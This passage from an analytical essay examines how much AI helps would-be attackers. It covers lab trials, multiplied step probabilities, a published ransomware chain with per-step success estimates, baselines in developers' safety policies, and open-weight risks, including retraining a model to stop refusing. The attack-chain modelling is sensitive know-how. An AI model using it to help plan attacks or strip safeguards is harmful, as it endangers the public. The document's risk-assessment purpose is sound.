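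Practical skill explains only part of the result, however. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. It focused on a task in which people had to work out a plan on the computer before carrying it out by hand. The original count suggested that 56 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if most had failed in the hands-on work.

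The notebooks show that by their last attempt, 31 of the 60 participants were following a plan that could not have worked, often after wrong advice from a model. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. So 31 of the 48 failures involved a faulty plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of these 31 people might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. But their finding undermines the idea that AI had solved the intellectual part of the work and that participants failed only because they lacked manual skill.

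The two trials are easier to reconcile if the models of mid-2025 gave useful but unreliable advice. Such advice can greatly improve a novice's score on separate questions, where novices start near zero and each right answer adds to the score. It helps much less with a workflow in which one bad piece of advice can ruin the result. The choice of measure makes the difference between the trials look even larger.

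| Result | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio | What kind of change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workflow, Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | Cannot tell |
| Growing cells, Hong and colleagues | 55% | 69% | +14 | 1.25 | Cheaper, and perhaps newly reachable for some |
| All computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues | about 5% | over 17% | about +12 | about 3.5 | Newly reachable for some novices |
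| Long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues | 58% | 53% | −5 | 0.92 | No gain found |
| First attempt at Los Alamos, *Press the Red Button, Dave* | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +40 | 3.0 | Cannot tell |

The gain in growing cells is about as large in points as the average gain on the computer, but far smaller as a ratio. The Los Alamos figures look the most dramatic, but they depend on two people, and after a second attempt the AI group was ahead by only one person.

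None of these changes is a new capability, and the trials could not have detected one. The researchers scored participants against known answers or established procedures, so someone must already have been able to do the work.

### Newer models and better users

The models in both trials are now about a year and a half old. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, developers released four leading models while the laboratory trial was running. Medical trials also lag behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review).

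Newer models would probably help novices more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded requests better. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected that in a repeat of the trial, only 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the workflow in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030, estimates that now look low. Nobody appears to have published a repeat by early December 2026, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

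Better models still have limits in laboratory research. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five recent AI systems the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41 percent of the criteria. The systems interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often revealed that they had the necessary knowledge, so a user who knows what hint to give may get much more from the same model. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that even professional researchers, who use AI a great deal, get less help from it in the laboratory than at their desks.

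A trial may also underestimate AI because participants use it poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of cells or equipment. In the computer trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent, so many novices would have done better by copying its answers. Practice might close some of this gap, but Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

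Real attackers could also keep trying for a year, and could ask for help on forums or by email, which the laboratory trial forbade for both groups. But they would have to find premises, equipment and materials, which the researchers supplied, and combine the separate tasks into one project. It isn't clear whether these differences make the trial overestimate or underestimate what novices could do. More time could reduce the measured uplift if people without AI caught up.

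METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers use for each release are still reliable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a large AI company, but it took four people more than a year. METR would accept a delay between a model's release and the next trial only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which excludes open-weight models.

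### Should trials study novices or experts?

Most of this research concerns novices, partly because they are easier to recruit and compare. Novices also far outnumber experts, which is a good reason to study them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass death if they could. That would be 300 among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. For the two groups to pose the same risk, each expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each novice. A tool that gave novices even a small chance of success could therefore add more risk than one that made experts much more likely to succeed.

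This argument is weak because it assumes that dangerous people are spread evenly across levels of expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and a government biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters in the United States in 2001. Experts should also benefit sooner, because they can tell when a model is wrong and already have the practical skills that it can't supply. If developers waited for novices to succeed before strengthening their safeguards, trained people might already have been using the same capability for some time.

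Between these extremes are people with a degree in biology but no experience of this work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible but untested in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on how well participants grew cells, but all their participants were close to beginners. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns people with basic relevant training, so this gap in the evidence affects the company's decisions about whether a model has reached it.

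Evidence on experts comes mainly from written tests. In its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described tests in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans, scoring 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully viable. AI clearly improved the experts' written work, but nobody carried out the plans, so the tests don't show whether AI enabled the experts to do something new or only made it easier to do what they already could.

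No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with lab work. Experts differ so much in background that two random groups might not be comparable unless they were large. Researchers could instead give each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. This would work for established procedures, but METR points out that success is much harder to define when a team of experts is attempting a novel design. Without a definition of success, researchers cannot run a trial that would detect a new capability.

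## Can small gains from AI add up to a new capability?

Many biology trials measured how much AI helped with one task at a time, but an attack usually takes several steps. Modest improvements at each step can multiply into a large improvement overall, and a modest saving can let an attacker try many more times.

### Gains across steps and attempts

Suppose a project has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. If AI raises each step to 70 percent, the overall chance becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8 percent. Making each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed makes the whole project 5.4 times as likely to succeed.

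A gain of that size at one step is plausible. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a baseline of 25 percent for an attacker's chance of creating working malware without AI. Experts estimated that the language models of the time raised this chance to between 30 and 35 percent, or up to 1.4 times the baseline.

Small gains can also put an outcome within a group's reach. With five attempts at the whole project, a group has a 15 percent chance of at least one success without AI and a 60 percent chance with it. If the group requires at least an even chance, AI puts the project within reach, even though every step was already possible without it.

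Extra attempts can have a similar effect without any improvement in skill. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, ten attempts produce 0.2 successes on average, and 1,000 produce 20. A trial that measured only the success rate per attempt would show no uplift.

AI might also remove steps altogether, which would help weak attackers most. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps. When the chain is long, a successful attack is more likely to come from a capable actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 50 percent chance of completing each step, and ten experts each have a 95 percent chance. If all of them try a ten-step project, about one novice and six experts should succeed. With five steps, about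 31 novices and eight experts should succeed.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this result to ESM3, an AI model for biology. It argues that the model could make four of seven steps easier and so effectively shorten the chain. This overstates the effect if the steps become only somewhat easier, because a step with a 70 percent chance of success still stops three attempts in ten. The choice of the four steps is also subjective, as the paper acknowledges.

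### When the gains don't multiply

The fivefold increase depends on all five steps improving and on their being independent.

| Project | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps, each rising from 50% to 70% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Four such steps and a fifth that stays at 1% | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.8 |
| Five steps that all depend on one skill, which 50% of groups have without AI and 70% with it | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |

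In the second row, the ratio is still large, but only about 18 more attempts in every 10,000 succeed. Even if AI made the other four steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success could not exceed 1 percent.

This bottleneck is the main reason to doubt that better advice alone will produce biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Chatbots help most with planning, while obtaining materials, preparing the agent and spreading it depend more on equipment and practical skill. But an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent, so an assessor who considers only one route will underestimate the attacker's chance of completing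 that stage. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation and biological design tools to weaken these barriers, so a developer would need to keep checking that the bottleneck still exists.

The third row shows what happens when the steps aren't independent and a group's skill determines whether it completes all of them or fails at the first. AI then multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 instead of 5.4. But the chance without AI is 50 percent, so an assessor who wrongly assumed independence would badly underestimate the danger even before AI is used.

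Multiplying the pass rates for each step gives the chance of completing them all if each rate is measured among people who passed every earlier step. Testing different people on separate tasks doesn't provide those rates. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in their laboratory trial by also counting how many people completed all three core tasks.

More attempts also give the police more chances to notice. If each attempt carries a 1 percent risk of ending the operation, an attacker who plans 1,000 attempts will make about 100 on average and can expect two successes instead of 20. The extra attempts still help, since an attacker who stops after ten can expect only about 0.2 successes.

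### A published estimate for ransomware

The most detailed published chains concern cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. In one, criminals break into a small company, steal its data and encrypt its files for ransom. The researchers used industry reports and expert review to estimate the chance that criminals without significant help from AI would complete each step.

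| Step | Most likely chance | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a public-facing application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run hostile code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control of the malware from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
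| Encrypt files and obstruct recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4 percent chance that an attack succeeds. The researchers assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. On those assumptions, 128 attacks would succeed each year and cause about $102 million in damage.

On these figures, if AI added ten percentage points to each of the three weakest steps, the overall chance would rise to 10.3 percent and the damage to about $165 million. If AI instead let the groups make twice as many attacks, with no improvement at any step, the damage would double to about $205 million. Both changes are hypothetical and assume that defenders don't react.

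Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change the estimates for this scenario, and used language models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. They estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, and the simulated experts gave the risk of detection as one reason.

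The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the table shows why. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 0.1 percent, and multiplying the high ends gives 43 percent. The nine estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but small errors compound just as small gains do. In the ransomware scenario, human experts expected far larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

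The method works especially poorly for new capabilities. If no amateur hackers currently attack uranium-processing plants, multiplying the number of amateur attackers by any amount of uplift gives zero. Someone would have to guess how many amateurs would start attacking them.

### Does it matter if every fact is public?

Another reason given for dismissing small contributions is that the model only repeats what people can already find. In January 2024, a US commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they provided no information "beyond what is already available on the internet". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quoted this conclusion with approval.

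The conclusion may have been right about the models of the time, but the reasoning is weak because it depends on people being able to find, recognise and combine the facts they need. In the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did far better than those with the internet alone. The laboratory trial found no such gain in completing the workflow, so the fact that information is public isn't enough to show whether AI adds a capability.

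An American judge faced a similar argument in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy, and the government went to court to stop publication of the technical passages. The editors said any diligent person could find the same information. The government replied that it could restrict even public facts if they became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

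In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that stopped publication while the case continued. Compilation was only part of his reasoning. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the design concepts were not in the public literature, and Warren agreed that some vital ones were not public. But he also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts mattered, asking the right questions and making good guesses.

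Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country needs a large industry and many skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. He accepted this bottleneck objection for anyone working in a basement. But the article might help a medium-sized country that already had the industry build a bomb sooner, by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He thought the time saved could matter, because only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American explosion.

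He justified the injunction by comparing the possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. The problem with this reasoning is that a terrible enough outcome can outweigh almost any doubt about whether the article would contribute to it.

Other people soon tested the claim that the information was hard to assemble. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in a recording from Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The court's order prevented Knoll from saying whether the article was accurate. The reporter may also have had an advantage over Morland if he knew from publicity about the case that there was something to find.

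The magazine remained under court restraint for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government gave up after newspapers published the secret information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* The government's retreat doesn't show that compiling the information had never been useful, because by then the secret was out. No appeals court ruled on the argument.

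### A secrecy argument that is hard to refute

The government had more lasting success when it used a similar argument to protect its own files. In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA paid for secret research into controlling human behaviour, called MKULTRA. In 1977, members of the public requested the names of the researchers and their institutions under the Freedom of Information Act. Chief Justice Burger held in *CIA v. Sims* (1985) that the CIA could withhold both, because someone familiar with the research might work out from a university's name who had done it.

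A judge could check that specific inference by asking how many people at the university worked in the field. But Burger's opinion also included a much broader remark: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a wider view. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* notes that the appeals court in Jones's GPS case quoted this line when it applied a mosaic theory to police surveillance.

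The mosaic theory holds that harmless facts can become revealing when combined. In *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), the American lawyer Jameel Jaffer observes that nobody disputes this as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument. It doesn't follow from the theory that a particular fact will become revealing.

David Pozen, then a law student, developed this criticism in a 2005 note for the Yale Law Journal. He accepted that the theory was essentially valid but argued that the government used it in ways nobody could disprove. An agency can say that even a dull document might complete the picture for an enemy who holds the other pieces. If the agency doesn't have to identify those pieces, the person requesting the document cannot show that they don't exist, so the argument can justify withholding almost anything. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.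 According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the government has used the argument increasingly often since the attacks of September 2001.

### What would count as evidence about AI?

The claim that a model's harmless-looking answers add up to a weapon can be hard to refute, and so can the opposite claim that some bottleneck will always stop an attacker. To make either claim testable, its supporters should say in advance which outcome they mean, who would achieve it, which steps the model affects and what result would prove them wrong.

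A trial could test compilation directly by comparing three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and a folder of relevant public documents organized by an expert, and one with the internet and the model. Compilation could explain the model's benefit if the folder helped as much as the model did, but it would not be what mattered if the group with the folder did no better than the group with only the internet. The task would have to be a harmless substitute, since a good folder on a real weapon would itself be dangerous.

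The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, because researchers can run a whole attack on a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues report that in one 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, but neither ever finished. GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished two runs out of ten. Claude Mythos Preview also averaged 22 but finished six out of ten, so the average number of steps completed is a poor guide to how often a model finishes. The completed runs show that partial skills can add up to a complete attack on this network.

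Anterola and colleagues propose a rule based on this test. Developers would strengthen their safeguards once the confidence interval for the completion rate, measured with a fixed amount of computing, had a lower end above zero. They intend this to prevent one lucky run from triggering stronger safeguards, but with the statistical method they specify, a single success in any number of runs is enough. If the rule required a lower end above 5 percent, a model would need three successes in ten runs.

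*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also sets numerical criteria for AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The model it tested exceeded some of them and fell short of others. Such criteria could still be set at the wrong level, but testing can show that a model does not meet them.

Biology has no comparable test of the whole chain. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) multiplies together the estimated chance of success at each step in a model's instructions. It estimates how often people might try from the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers cannot check such estimates against real outcomes.

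Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest looking for gains at the stages most likely to stop an attacker: obtaining materials, preparing the agent and spreading it. Their proposed biological threshold would require experts to estimate the gain at each of these stages and combine the results, including the uncertainty. Nobody has yet produced these estimates. Until they exist, a high score on planning questions or a low estimated gain at one practical step is only weak evidence of whether the whole attack has become possible.

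## Which baseline should a new model be compared with?

Even if researchers could reliably estimate an attacker's chance of success with a new model, they would still have to choose a baseline to compare it with. A *pre-AI baseline* excludes modern AI, for example by assuming people have only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that with a post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

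### Five modest increases

Suppose the chance of a certain kind of severe attack was 1 percent a year before modern AI, and that five successive releases each raise it by 20 percent.

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – | – |
| First | 1.20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 1.44% | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 1.73% | 20% | 73% |
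| Fourth | 2.07% | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 2.49% | 20% | 149% |

If each release raises the risk by 20 percent over the previous one, the fifth leaves it at about 2.5 times its original level. Under a rule that allows increases of up to 25 percent, all five releases would pass with a post-AI baseline, but the second would already fail with a pre-AI one. The post-AI rule doesn't limit the total increase, so 13 such releases could all pass while raising the risk more than tenfold. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule for police surveillance also doesn't limit the total effect of successive smaller changes.

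A developer can also make any increase look smaller by releasing models more often. Ten releases that each add about 9.5 percent produce about the same total increase as five that each add 20 percent. A yearly limit would remove this advantage, but it would have to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each raised the risk by 1 percent a month, the risk would more than triple in a year.

Other industries use relative standards without this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of GAMAB, a European transport principle named from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must not introduce more risk than the best existing one, so the standard becomes stricter as trains get safer. A post-AI baseline instead compares a new model with the most dangerous one on the market, so the standard becomes looser as models get more capable, much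 as homeowners might lose protection under *Kyllo* once heat cameras were in general public use.

### Which baselines do developers use?

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies in 2025 and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Some current policies are clearer, but they still differ.

OpenAI compares a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons to what the tools of 2021 offered, and it kept that date in its separate governance framework of May 2026. The threshold for novel weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns work that would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if people had only the best AI models of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline "without generative AI" for misuse.

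Meta rewrote its policy in April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The old test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so two companies with equally dangerous models could each have cited the other's model as evidence that its own was not unique. The test in Meta's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and both models could do that.

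| Developer | Baseline for deciding that a model is dangerous | How other companies' models count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2021 tools for biology and chemistry; 2024 for AI self-improvement; no date for cybersecurity | Considered when judging whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons; no date for known ones | May help justify going ahead, with extra reporting |
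| Google | No generative AI, for misuse | Considered when judging the remaining risk of misuse |
| Meta | No date | Tested alongside Meta's own models as a "reference class" |

The dates matter because Anthropic's baseline includes GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, while OpenAI's includes no capable chatbot. This may make little difference in biology, where OpenAI and RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the models they studied in 2024. The difference could grow if a company moved its date forward every few years, because each new model would then be compared with more capable ones and gradual increases could be missed.

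OpenAI and Google generally use an older baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but consider rivals' models when deciding how much protection it needs. This is reasonable, since a company should know that its model is dangerous even if others are too, and rivals' models can sensibly affect its response. But the decision about safeguards determines what the public can use, so a strict pre-AI threshold offers little protection if a company can then waive them by citing a competitor's model.

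### What happens if a rival has weaker safeguards?

OpenAI's 2025 policy lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

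If two companies both followed the requirement to stay more protective, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Once OpenAI had lowered its safeguards to just above a rival's, the rival could not lower its own and still be more protective than OpenAI. But a single company without such a rule could keep lowering its safeguards, and the others could keep lowering theirs to just above that company's level.

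Anthropic's original 2023 policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

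In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this exception with a commitment to some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and a list of stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards that it might lower if others didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker promises and commits to going further mainly if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

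If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a report that compares it with competitors, describes the benefits of continuing, and explains what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

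Google's policy sets fewer conditions. When the company assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether a similar public model has weaker protection. If so, it expects its own release to add little risk. The policy doesn't require Google to announce the adjustment or to keep its protection stronger than the rival's. But Google doesn't include rivals' models among the factors it lists for deploying models that could speed up AI research or escape human control.

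### When would total risk stay the same?

These clauses assume that lowering one company's safeguards adds little risk once another company's are already weak. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London non-profit, examines when this would be true. It found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models.

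To use a rival's model as the baseline, a developer would have to know how capable that model is and how well its safeguards work. Companies find this hard even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A rival may also keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate the rival's safeguards.

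Williams and colleagues give three conditions that must hold for the total risk from deliberate misuse to stay the same. Attackers must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. An attacker who already uses a famous chatbot may not know that an obscure model would be more helpful, or may lack the computing power to run it.

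To see why the last condition matters, suppose an attack has two independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success without AI. One company's model raises the first step's chance to 90 percent, and another company's model does the same for the second step.

| Models available to the attacker | Chance of completing both steps |
|---|---|
| Neither | 25% |
| Either one alone | 45% |
| Both | 81% |

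The models are equally dangerous on their own, but the first one released raises the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and the second raises it by 36. A developer that compared only the models' overall scores would wrongly conclude that its release added nothing.

Accidents, by contrast, depend on how many people use a model. If chatbots sometimes give harmful medical advice, a second company that relaxes its safeguards puts its own customers at risk too. The risk that AI systems escape human control may also add up across models. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, two could have about a 2 percent chance, or more if they helped each other. The argument from equal models is therefore strongest for misuse and weak for accidents and loss of control, so Google's narrower use of it is sensible.

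Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could erode even if assessments are accurate. The least responsible company could set the standard for everyone, causing a sudden race to the bottom. Or many companies could each accept a small increase without anyone noticing the total rise. The five releases in the first table show the second process, which would be hard to detect if each company published only its own latest increase.

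### The case for a post-AI baseline

A developer deciding whether to release a model should consider what the decision will change. If attackers already know about and can freely use another model that is equally useful to them, withholding the new one would prevent almost no attacks, but it would deny the model to doctors, researchers and people defending computer systems. Similarly, a model that strictly refuses dangerous questions will also refuse some legitimate ones.

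The post-AI baseline can also help evaluators decide which models need the most scrutiny. Tse and colleagues suggest the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that relative risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good data.

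Anthropic also argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals and on its own progress not pushing them to move faster, and outsiders can't easily check either claim.

Williams and Freund think the underlying problem is real, and that it is better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise to pause that it would break. They argue that under the old policy, the company would have had an incentive to claim its added risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy doesn't remove that incentive, since a small added risk can still help justify going ahead, but it requires Anthropic to publish more of its reasoning.

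The argument for matching a rival's weaknesses is weaker when the rival could still fix its safeguards or withdraw its model, since either would remove the justification. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against judging open-weight releases only against earlier ones, because published weights remain available and each release would permanently raise the baseline for the next. This concern applies to comparisons like the one OpenAI made between its gpt-oss models and other open-weight models.

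### Why can't everyone use the same excuse?

Most people would reject this reasoning in other fields. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. A laboratory that might leak a dangerous virus isn't excused by another laboratory's equally poor security, because each leak would be a separate disaster.

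There are also only perhaps three to ten companies at the frontier of AI, so each one's share of the risk can't be negligible if the total is large. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total chance is 4.9 percent, and the fifth developer adds almost a full percentage point, which no ordinary safety regulator would consider small.

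The result changes if each developer is much more dangerous. If each of the five has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 96.9 percent, and the fifth adds only 3.1 percentage points because a catastrophe was already very likely. Each developer could truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the total by only that much, even though all five stopping would remove the whole risk. Marginal risk can therefore look smallest when total risk is highest, and comparing each developer with a baseline that includes all the others leaves most of the risk attributed to no one.

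The most serious objection to the post-AI baseline is that it is a bad rule for an industry whose members could agree to hold back together, even if it correctly describes what one company's decision would change. It also makes agreement harder, because every company that goes ahead gives the next one a better excuse. Williams and colleagues note that some courts have rejected a similar excuse in asbestos cases. If a worker was exposed at five mines and any two would have been enough to make him ill, each owner could say that its own precautions would not have saved him, but these courts would still hold all five liable.

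Anthropic's policy tries to use comparison with competitors to raise safety standards. If all its serious competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk from their most capable models, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection, and to delay its own models until it does. This helps only if companies can verify each other's safeguards, which is equally difficult whether they want to raise standards or lower them.

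### What would reporting both baselines reveal?

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reporting results against both baselines would be even more useful, because each result calls for a different response.

| Increase over pre-AI baseline | Increase over post-AI baseline | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
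| Small | Small | The model adds little danger |
| Large | Small | The danger is already available, so one company's restraint will not remove it |
| Large | Large | This company's decision matters a great deal |

In the second case, governments might need to regulate every developer or strengthen other defences, such as checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. A company would hide that need if it reported only the post-AI result, and would exaggerate what it could achieve by withholding its model if it reported only the pre-AI result.

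Researchers could compare a new model with both baselines in one trial with three groups: people without AI, people with the best model already available, and people with the new model. Suppose their success rates are 5, 24 and 26 percent. The rate with the new model is 21 percentage points above the pre-AI baseline but only two above the post-AI baseline. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 45 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the larger difference, and about 7,300 per group for the smaller one. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. A developer that used only a post-AI baseline could therefore nearly always report no statistically significant increase, even if a series of small increases had made success five times as likely.

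Results without AI are hard to measure in a trial now that search engines include it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, then calculates how much the models add. This method works for crimes people already commit, but it can't provide an ordinary baseline for the risk of losing control of an AI system, because that risk doesn't exist without the AI.

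Anthropic's policy comes close to double reporting. The company promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its contribution is small compared with other developers'. Absolute risk is the total danger, not the increase over a pre-AI baseline, but reporting it would also reveal a gradual rise that the post-AI comparison misses. Such reporting is still uncommon. Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that most evaluations did not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and proprietary models.

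## How much does releasing a model's weights add?

Publishing a model's weights changes who can use the model and whether anybody can stop them. A release can therefore add risk even if a rival already sells access to a more capable model. Comparisons between models usually measure only what each can do, so they can leave out this risk.

### Ability and access

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use or recall copies, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it for something harmless. Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people in China used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

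Suppose an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time without AI, 40 percent with a strong closed model and 20 percent with a weaker open one. The closed model's developer stops some attackers from getting AI help. Once the open model is available, those attackers use it, and their success rate rises from 5 percent to 20 percent.

| Attackers the closed model's developer stops | Average success before the open release | Average success after it | Increase in points |
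|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5% | 22% | 13.5 |
| 50% | 22.5% | 30% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 36.5% | 38% | 1.5 |

How much an open release adds depends heavily on how well the closed models' safeguards work, which test scores alone don't show. If the safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, releasing the weaker model more than doubles the average chance of success. If they stop only one in ten, the release hardly changes that chance.

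### The 2024 framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduces a six-step framework for judging the marginal risk of open weights, which is the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper applies the framework to two examples.

| Step | Automated searches for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
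|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, targeting people they know and public figures |
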